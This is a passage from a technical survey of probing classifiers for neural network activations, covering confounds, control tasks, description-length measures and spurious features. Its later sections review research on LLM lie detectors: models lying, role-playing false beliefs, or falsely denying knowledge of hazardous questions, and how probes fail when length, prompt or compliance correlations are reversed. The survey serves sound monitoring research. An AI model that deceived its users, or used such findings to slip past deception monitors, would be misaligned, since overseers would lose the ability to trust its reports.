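If $X$ is as long as $A$, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $X$ is half as long, the score has the right sign but drops from 1.25 in training to 0.75 (taking $\|A\| = 1$). If $X$ is longer than $A$, the probe gets every answer wrong. We could not foresee these failures from the training data, because B was constant and so had no correlation with A.

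On the city statements, a truth probe trained only on sentences beginning with "Alice" worked well on sentences beginning with "Bob", so the name hardly changed how the model represents truth. A probe trained on plain statements worked much less well on negated ones. A plain statement is true when it names the right country, so the probe can learn to detect either truth or the right country, but a negated statement is true when it names the wrong country.

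The remedy is to vary B in the training data, even if only A is of interest. If half of the examples with A and half of those without it contain B, the terms in $B$ and $X$ cancel from the difference of means, which leaves exactly $2A$. This only works for features that the experimenter thought to vary.

### Adding relationships between concepts

Some vectors describe the step from one concept to another, such as from the digit 1 to the digit 2. We might expect the vector from 1 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 to point in the same direction as the vector from 1 to 3. Walker (2024) tested this in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, using a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits.

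Walker compared two kinds of vector between digits. The first is the direction of a linear probe trained to tell two digits apart. The second, the concept boundary vector, is computed only from examples near the border between them. An algorithm pairs activations of one digit with their nearest neighbours among the activations of the other, scales the difference within each pair to length one, and finds the vector that best fits these differences. For each kind, Walker added the vector from one digit to a second to the vector from the second to a third. The sum counted as a success if, of the eight vectors from the first digit to digits other than the second, it was most similar to the one leading to the third. Both kinds of vector succeeded in most cases, but boundary vectors did so considerably more often.

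This is weaker evidence about the network than it may seem. If each step were the difference between two class means, the sum would be right by arithmetic:

$$(m_2 - m_1) + (m_3 - m_2) = m_3 - m_1$$

This holds for any three groups of points, including random ones. A probe can fail the test because its direction also depends on how the two groups scatter, which differs from pair to pair. The test therefore mostly measures how closely a method behaves like a difference of means. It also uses digits, which exclude each other, so it doesn't measure whether two concepts can be detected together. In a larger image model, boundary vectors also had fewer border pairs to draw on in later layers. Walker notes that the vectors might then overfit to the few that remained, although further checks did not suggest that they had.

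### When to combine and when to label the composite

Combining probes makes the most sense when the composite is just a list of its parts, the parts vary independently, and examples of the composite are too rare to collect. Even then, errors accumulate. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 texts contain A, 1,000 contain B and 100 contain both. Each probe catches 90% of the texts with its concept and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so about two thirds of the texts it flags contain the concept. If the probes' errors are independent, flagging only the texts that both probes flag finds 81 of the 100 composite texts but also includes about 101 wrong ones. About four fifths of those mistakes contain exactly one of the two concepts. Texts with exactly one part are therefore the most useful to label, both for testing a combination and for improving it.

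Correlation between simple concepts harms some composite probes more than others. Suppose 80% of the white birds in the training data are small, and 20% of the others are. If $W$ and $S$ are the true directions for "white" and "small", the difference of means for "white" is $2W + 1.2S$, because it includes much of the difference in size. If half of all the birds are white, the difference of means for "small" is $2S + 1.2W$. Adding the two gives $3.2(W + S)$, which is still the right direction for "small and white". Subtracting the second from the first gives $0.8(W - S)$, compared with $2(W - S)$ if colour and size had been unrelated. The signal for "white but not small" is therefore much weaker, and it would be safer to label some large white birds.

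Probe outputs are also often poorly calibrated, so predictions given a probability of 0.8 aren't right 80% of the time. With few examples and thousands of weights, logistic regression can push its outputs close to 0 or 1, and the product of such outputs isn't a reliable probability. A compromise is to label a few dozen examples of the composite and use them to fit a small model on the two scores, with one weight for each and an offset. Stein and colleagues' test does essentially this. The small model corrects for different scales and partly for correlated parts, but it can't recover information that neither probe captured, and it can't represent "exactly one of the two concepts is present". Representing that requires a product of the scores or a new probe.

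Some composites cannot be broken down into a list of simpler concepts. A hot dog is not a dog that is hot, as Stein and colleagues point out, and their method cannot distinguish a car that is small and blue from a blue car that is small for its kind. A more important example is "lie". A lie involves a false statement and an intention to deceive, but a probe for falsehood and a probe for deceptive intent are not enough to identify one. If Ann gives the wrong date by mistake and Ben misleads her with statements that are all true, their conversation contains both a falsehood and an intention to deceive, but no lie. As with the red square and the green circle, the composite depends on how the parts are related. To lie, a speaker has to believe that the statement is false and make it in order to deceive.

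For concepts like this, the training data should contain labelled lies along with honest mistakes, misleading truths and conversations like Ann and Ben's. A new probe can then use any representation the model has of the relationship. Deception probes trained without such examples can detect something else instead.

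## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself?

A new probe trained on the whole activation can learn composite concepts that no combination of simple probes could detect. This flexibility also makes its accuracy harder to interpret, because a classifier can learn many tasks from almost any rich input. For example, a large image classifier can learn to recognise cats from raw pixels, although the camera that recorded them does nothing to identify cats. Similarly, a probe that does well on a network's activations may have computed much of the concept itself.

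### Fitting random labels

A linear probe in $d$ dimensions has $d$ weights and an offset. It fits $n$ training examples perfectly if

$$w \cdot a_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

where each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. These are $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns. If $n$ is at most $d+1$ and the points are in general position, so that no equation's left-hand side is a combination of the others, there is a solution for every possible labelling. In a plane, for example, a line can split three points in any way we like, as long as they don't all lie on one line. With four points it can fail, as it does for the four cases of "exactly one".

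Kantamneni and colleagues trained their probes on at most 1,024 examples of Gemma-2-9B activations, which have 3,584 entries each. A linear probe can fit that many examples perfectly even if the labels are random. With 7,170 examples, twice the number of probe parameters (one weight per entry plus a bias), it could still fit half of all possible labellings, by a theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965.

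Accuracy on the training data therefore means very little. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin flip is right half the time on new examples, so researchers score probes on held-out data. They usually also regularise the probe by adding a penalty such as $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the training loss, which discourages the large weights that a probe often needs to fit individual examples.

### Random labels for words

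Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal every kind of memorisation, because the test examples can have things in common with the training examples, such as words. A probe that memorises "dog" as a noun will label "dog" correctly in sentences it has never seen.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random category and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The random categories had the same frequencies as the real ones. A probe has to recognise the word from its activation and remember its category, since knowledge of grammar doesn't help. This is possible because most words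 in the test sentences also occur in the 39,832 training sentences.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, in per cent.

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
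| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real categories and by 21.6 on the random ones. A probe that can learn arbitrary categories this well would probably score highly on parts of speech whether or not ELMo's representations were organised by them. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Making the probes smaller reduced this memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real categories, but dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reduce it for the multilayer probes on this task.

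The larger probes also often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in names like "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probes themselves combined one sign that the word was plural with another that it was part of a name.

The control score also depends on the representation being probed. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because the first layer is closer to the input, which makes individual words easier to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting. It reached 74.5% on random categories and would have counted as the least selective in the study, but another of the paper's tests suggested that the probe itself contributed less than this result implies. This casts doubt on the assumption that success on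 random labels must come entirely from the probe.

A probe can be highly selective even when it relies on a feature that is only correlated with the property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

### Sentences, questions and positions

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Sentences rarely repeat, so if each one gets its own random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help with the test sentences, and the control score stays near chance however powerful the probe is.

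*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes for a parity task (whether a count is odd or even) on labels shuffled between whole sequences. Their average accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored almost exactly 1. Because the control probes scored at chance, selectivity here is just the real probes' accuracy minus chance. The control is still worth running, because a score above chance would reveal a leak between the training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

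Selectivity also depends on how the random labels are distributed. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed models that take images and text for their answers to 191 multiple-choice questions, and used controls in which each of the four options was equally likely. Selectivity was above 25 points at one token position and below 10 at another. The correct answer was A for 71 of the questions, so a probe that ignored the activations and always answered A would be right 37% of the time, against about 25% on the control labels. Its selectivity would be 12 points, well below the result at the first position. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing the control labels from the distribution of the real labels.

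For longer texts, a good control has to randomise the labels while preserving the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from a hidden state. Some token positions had higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomised which questions succeeded there. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

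### An activation can't know more than the text

Asking whether a network encodes a property or the probe has just learned it may be the wrong question. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. They start from mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

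$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. The network computes $R$ from the text $S$ alone, and processing can lose information but not create it, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two texts produce exactly the same activations, which is plausible for vectors of real numbers, then the text can in principle be reconstructed from them, and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would therefore find as much information about grammar in the activations as there is in the text, so its score would depend on the language and not on the network.

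If the aim is to estimate this information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, except by chance in a finite sample, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves a lot of it.

Pimentel and colleagues compared the activations of multilingual BERT, a language model, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information as fastText's vectors, because they also determine which word is present. Yet with the best probes the researchers could train, the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimate for BERT was lower than the one for fastText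 by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. The information was there, but the probes couldn't learn to extract it from a limited amount of data. An encrypted book is an extreme example of this problem, since it contains everything the original does but is useless to a reader without the key. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, although they don't propose a measure.

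### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using a probe. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because Alice needs only $-\log_2 p$ bits to send a label that the probe gives probability $p$. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

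One way to do this is the online code. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ categories. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

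Here $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels, $S$ for the number of blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels, and the first 100 take 1 bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 gives every later label a probability of 0.95, each later label takes 0.074 bits, and the total is about 167 bits. If the probe instead gives every label a probability of 0.5 until it has seen 500, and 0.95 after that, the total is about 537 bits. The second total is higher because that probe needed more examples to become equally good. The other version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the two versions gave similar results.

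Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits. Sending the labels without any activations would take about 5,100 thousand bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Code, real | Code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
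| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On the word embeddings, which don't depend on context, the probe was more accurate on the random categories than on the real ones, but the code for the random ones was longer. Across ten probe sizes on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random categories in eight cases, while the code was always shorter for the real ones. The variational code also removes units the probe doesn't need. On the first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real categories, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

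Description length measures how easily a probe can extract information from a network's activations. It is the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Encrypting the activations would preserve their information but make the code much longer. However, Belinkov points out that the code's length depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the network, and a short code doesn't show that the network uses the information.

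### Untrained networks and the text itself

Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network. The SAE experiments on networks with random weights used the same idea. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe on an untrained network scored 96.3% on parts of speech, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The untrained network received ELMo's trained word embeddings, and its random layers mixed in information from neighbouring words, which gave the probe enough to learn from.

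This baseline varies by task. Voita and Titov replaced everything above ELMo's word embeddings with random weights. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 91.3% from the embeddings alone, 95.7% with random layers on top and 97.8% with ELMo's trained first layer. The random layers therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. For identifying the type of a phrase, the corresponding accuracies were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so most of the improvement required training.

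An even simpler baseline is a classifier that uses only the input text. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained a probe on the 410-million-parameter model Pythia to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. The probe reached 93% accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer would give 66.9%, but a classifier that used only the last word before the verb reached 84.7%, so the relevant gain is about 8 points rather than 26. The sentences were supposed to be difficult because each had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". But if the last word is usually such a noun, a classifier can learn to predict the opposite of that noun's number. Word counts were a similarly strong baseline in AxBench.

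The same study used control tasks throughout as it followed 12 concepts over 19 checkpoints in the training of two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues subtracted the control from both accuracy and a measure of how strongly the gradient of the model's prediction loss lies along the probe's directions. The subtraction made this measure much more reliable. When they trained the part-of-speech probes on between a quarter and a sixty-fourth of the data, the uncorrected measure peaked at 1.7 to 3.1 times its original value, while the corrected measure peaked at 0.98 to 1.14 times the original.

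*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with three controls: shuffled labels, word features from the text, and activations compressed to 64 numbers by a random projection. The projection keeps some of the original information, so it isn't a chance baseline, and high accuracy on it doesn't necessarily come from the probe itself.

### Subtracting a baseline can mislead

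*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) is named for the difference between a probe's accuracy and that of a text-only classifier, and it shows how attributing this difference to the network can be wrong. Its probes try to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training by separating those questions from a reference set. The two sets may also differ in style or topic, so the probe's accuracy has to be corrected for differences in the text.

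Braun simulated activations in which the two sets differed only in such surface features, so a test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. When the text-only classifier had 96 features, the same number as the simulated activations, the largest excess over all layers gave a false alarm 3% of the time. The rate rose to 53% with 400 features and 99% with 1,200. The larger classifiers had more weights to learn from the same few hundred examples, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, so the probe appeared to have found something extra. A text classifier that counts short character sequences can easily have thousands of features.

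Braun's remedy is to compare layers. Let $B_\ell$ be the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $B_{\text{text}}$ that of the text-only classifier. If the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, then

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(B_\ell - B_{\text{text}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell B_\ell$$

and the size of the text-only classifier no longer matters. The result now depends on how accuracy changes with depth, which can also happen for reasons unrelated to memorisation. On real Pythia models, accuracy varied by up to 29 points between layers for two sets of texts from the reference data alone. Braun estimated and subtracted this variation, but the estimate was itself noisy. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once the noise was included.

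### When a probe finds nothing

The method also detected nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. That training may still have left a trace in the models' activations, because the result covers only one linear method, applied at particular tokens with a limited number of examples.

A failed probe is generally weak evidence that a concept is absent. The labels may not match the concept as the network represents it, as with "black" and "white" in the Othello model. The information may also be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% at predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, while a simpler probe, the closest equivalent of a linear one, scored 89.0%. But the probe with a hidden layer also scored 93.0% on the control task, so it is hard to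 tell whether it found information the simpler probe had missed or learned more of the task from the labels.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. In *Refit the Probe*, linear probes reached accuracies of only 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers in one group of models. A probe with a hidden layer did no better, at 0.525 and 0.517, which makes it less likely that the linear probes did poorly because they were linear.

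A failed probe is also easier to interpret if researchers know how strong a signal the method could have detected. Braun planted signals of known size in simulated activations. The test detected signals of size 1.5 on the simulation's scale 86% of the time in one simulation and 78% in the other, but it missed many signals smaller than about 1. Researchers could plant signals in real activations in the same way to learn which effects a failed probe makes unlikely and which the method would have missed anyway.

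## How does a correlated feature pass for the concept?

Suppose someone trains a probe to detect lies on data where lies tend to be short and honest answers long, and 90% of the examples fit this pattern. A probe that uses only length scores 90% on the training data and on held-out data from the same source. On new data where length is unrelated to honesty, it scores 50%. If the pattern reverses, so that 90% of the examples are long lies or short honest answers, it scores 10%.

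Length is a nuisance feature here, a property that can stand in for the concept because it is correlated with the concept in the data. The table compares the length probe with two others. One detects lying itself but makes random errors 10% of the time. The other uses both lying and length, so it is right whenever they agree, and its output is random when they don't.

| Probe reads | Same source | Independent | Reversed | Only examples where the two disagree |
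|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Honesty, with errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 95% | 75% | 55% | 50% |

Held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish the length probe from the honesty probe, and it is highest for the mixed probe. Control tasks don't help either, since random labels are as unrelated to length as they are to honesty. The other columns distinguish the probes, but only someone who already suspects that length is a confound can fill them in.

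### Detecting a concept that isn't there

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained probes for a concept that a network had no reason to represent. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset to tell whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never" or "nobody". These words are more common in contradictions, but the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa only on pairs without them, so negation could not help it with the task.

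They then trained probes to detect negation words from RoBERTa's final representation, using datasets in which contradiction and negation agreed to different degrees. When the two were uncorrelated, agreeing in half of the examples, the probe was about 50% accurate, as it should be if the representation contains no trace of negation. The probe's accuracy rose with the agreement, because it could use the contradiction feature instead. The same happened on artificial sentences, where the task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length. When a representation did contain the concept, the probe was about 94.5% accurate without correlation. Adding correlation raised its accuracy further but made it a worse detector of the concept.

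To measure this, Kumar and colleagues proposed a spuriousness score. It uses only the examples in which the concept and the nuisance disagree with their usual pattern:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe on these examples}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe on these examples}}\,\right|$$

The researchers get the clean probe by training it on data in which the nuisance has only one value. If the honesty probe in the table above is the clean one, the length probe has a score of 1 and the mixed probe has a score of $1 - 50/90$, or 0.44. On the artificial sentences, they could also change a sentence's length and directly measure how far a classifier's prediction moved. This shift correlated with the score at 0.83 and 0.95 in two settings. Computing the score requires a nuisance label for every example.

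### Why a probe uses a feature it doesn't need

A probe often uses the nuisance feature even when the concept alone is enough to classify every example. Kumar and colleagues proved this for max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. Logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same direction if it trains long enough on data it can separate perfectly, and perfect separation is easy when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

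Suppose there are four training examples, where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is the nuisance. The examples with the concept are at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and those without it are at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The nuisance agrees with the concept in two of the four cases, so it predicts the concept no better than chance. A probe along $(1, 0)$ uses only the concept, classifies all four examples correctly and has a margin of 1. But a probe along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives both positive examples a score of 1.41 and both negative ones −1.41, so its margin is 1.41, the largest possible. The max-margin probe therefore gives the nuisance as much weight as the concept, and a new example at $(1, -1)$, where the concept is present and the nuisance isn't, gets a score of zero.

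The proof depends on whether the nuisance feature is correlated with the concept among the examples nearest the boundary. The theorem even assumes that the representation keeps the two in separate coordinates, which should make a clean probe as easy as possible to learn.

A tilted probe makes it harder to delete a concept from a representation. A common method, null-space projection, trains a probe for the unwanted concept, scales its direction $w$ to length one, and replaces every activation $a$ with $a - (w \cdot a)\,w$. It then trains another probe on the result and repeats. One step with the probe from the example changes $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$ and $(3, -1)$ to $(2, -2)$. The concept is still readable from the second point, but the two coordinates are now always equal and opposite, so nobody can separate the concept from the nuisance.

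Kumar and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. On MultiNLI, repeated projection reduced the classifier to chance accuracy at every level of correlation except zero. On two datasets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not reliably prevent damage. In one run on the artificial sentences, the classifier had come to depend on sentence length by the time accuracy began to fall, and changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 0.25. These results also undermine "amnesic probing", in which researchers remove a concept this way and treat any loss of performance as evidence that the network was using it.

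### Concept vectors trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied how much ordinary probes rely on correlated features that nobody has planted. They used the image classifier ResNet50 and 148 concepts such as "horse", "car" and "building". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. They ran this probe on further images that did not contain the concept and collected those it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives. For "horse", the second probe was therefore trained without any images of horses, though many of its images may well have shown pastures.

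On held-out images, the second probes detected the original concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the ordinary probe than they seem. The false positives are negatives that this probe classified as positive, so they necessarily differ from other negatives along its direction. A probe trained on them would point partly the same way even if the original direction were perfect. Some false positives for "horse" may also be cows, which share real features with horses. Still, the experiment shows that 81% accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe detects, since a probe trained without the concept comes within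 seven points of it.

The researchers also proposed three kinds of alignment metric, which are better evidence:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy on images whose backgrounds have been swapped for random ones without the concept. For the ordinary probe, accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, barely above guessing.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from the part of the image where the object is. It was 0.161 for the ordinary probe.
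- Augmentation robustness measures how little a change that should not matter, such as flipping the image, moves the activation along the concept direction. The ordinary probe scored 0.989 for flips and 0.938 for new backgrounds, where 1 is perfect.

Augmentation robustness is the least informative of these, because a random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to any change and would also score close to 1. Hard accuracy is also imperfect, because a horse pasted onto a random background may disturb the network in ways unrelated to the probe. Probes trained to match the object's outline lost much less accuracy, falling from 0.633 to 0.590, but they were not very accurate to begin with. Using the same probe weights at every position in the image raised normal accuracy to 0.848 and hard accuracy to 0.571.

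### Where the correlations come from

In text, the most familiar confounds are length, format and topic. *Rift* (2026) reports that lie probes on a small Qwen model, each trained on one of three subjects (geography, science or history), perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two. Topic therefore can't explain their success, but the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned that template.

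When a language model wrote the examples of only one class, authorship is correlated with the concept. In the code-correctness pairs that Ribeiro and colleagues reused from earlier work, each correct program is the benchmark's solution and each incorrect one is a language model's failed attempt. A probe could therefore separate them by style without representing whether either program works.

A probe can also predict the label from the prompt. If a model answers honestly under one system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and lies under another, the activations for each answer also contain information about which prompt was used.

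Labels can also record a proxy for the concept. A program is usually labeled "correct" if it passes the benchmark's tests. If the tests are incomplete, some faulty programs get that label too, and a probe that matched the labels perfectly would detect passing the tests rather than correctness. Evaluating the probe on more data labeled the same way can't reveal the difference.

### What counts as a lie?

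Deception probes have nearly all of these problems. Labelling a model's lies requires knowing what it believes. Researchers usually take a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. That separates lies from honest mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether a model is lying when it role-plays a conspiracy theorist and says that the Moon landing was staged.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, decided that it has, because the statement contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Their reason is practical, since the user receives the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. Someone who wants to catch an intention to deceive could reasonably choose the opposite label, and a probe that follows the character's beliefs would then be right. The definition of the concept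 determines which features count as confounds.

Training a model to lie doesn't solve the problem. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Cooney and colleagues that existing models fine-tuned to lie often do not hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. In those cases, the model's "lies" would be false statements that it does not believe to be false.

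### Stress tests for lie detectors

von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models that answered factual questions as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested eight probes from earlier work. At first each answer came with the system prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone was enough to identify every falsehood. For a fairer test, the researchers put the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt.

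Three further tests reverse a correlation that is common in training data:

- Likelihood: true statements are usually more probable to a model than false ones. Here the prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, along with examples of wrong answers, so a false answer is the more probable one.
- Persona belief: the prompt gives the model a character who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not voice that belief.
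- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer breaks this rule, "(13)", and the false one follows it, "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and identifies each probe by its training data. The last row is for a new probe that the researchers built.

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
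| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
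| The same kind of statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All of these probes look useful when each answer is paired with its own prompt, but when the answers share a prompt, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" ranks most lies above the truth. Several rankings in the compliance column are almost exactly backwards, much like the length probe's on reversed data. The only earlier probe that did well on compliance scored 0.956 there and 0.000 on persona belief.

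The probe trained on replies to the same prompt shows that controlling for one correlated feature can leave another in place. The system prompt had no predictive value in its training data, and its score hardly changed when the answers shared a prompt. But the honest replies in that data repeated information from the prompt and the dishonest ones contradicted it, so truth was still correlated with agreement with the prompt. This may be why the probe did so badly on compliance.

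The new probe's training data includes questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The researchers supplied both the right and the wrong answer and labelled them by factual correctness, so the compliant and likely answer was false in those examples but true in others. The probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the shared prompt is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters. The probe also stayed above 0.900 on all three models with either kind of prompt.

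There are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt, so something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused the low score.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Al Zami and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916.

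The researchers tested directions built from role-play, computed as the model's average activation in deceptive roles minus its average in honest ones. Adding roles that deny knowledge improved the ranking on this dataset, but apparently because the directions detected the wording of a denial. To check, the researchers kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On Llama, every role-play direction then scored within the range of most of 1,000 random directions.

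The researchers also built a direction for knowledge. They wrote the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and took the difference of means. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. But the training data had a topic confound, because only the replies were held constant and the questions could still differ. A classifier that read only the questions could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time, and still 86% of the time after the researchers wrote matched pairs.

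Also, a detector with a high AUROC can perform poorly at a usable cut-off. When Al Zami and colleagues set the cut-off to flag at most 1% of honest answers, none of their six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

Other studies suggest the same. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but were fragile under distribution shift. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements, tested them on ten deception datasets, and considered using a different probe for each dataset. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gives an upper limit on performance, because it requires labelled examples of the deception the probe is meant to detect.

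### Does isolating the fault help?

The obvious remedy is to make the two sides of the data differ only in the concept. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with code correctness. They first varied how they computed the direction, in 576 configurations across four models and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and the harder BigCodeBench. They used each direction to pick the correct program out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

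The difference of means generally beat PCA, but no other choice was reliably better. On BigCodeBench, a direction averaged over all tokens of the program reached 71–77% accuracy, compared with 48–54% at the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, with 65–75% against 50–64%. A single reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a model represents correctness.

Next, they built pairs of solutions that differ only by a bug. A program made one small edit to a correct solution, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, and the researchers kept the edited version if it failed the tests. The table shows how well directions found with different training data did on the original task, averaged over the other settings.

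| Training data for the difference of means | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, failed attempts by a model | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+, another benchmark | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Same benchmark, one-edit bugs | 19.6% | 47.6% |

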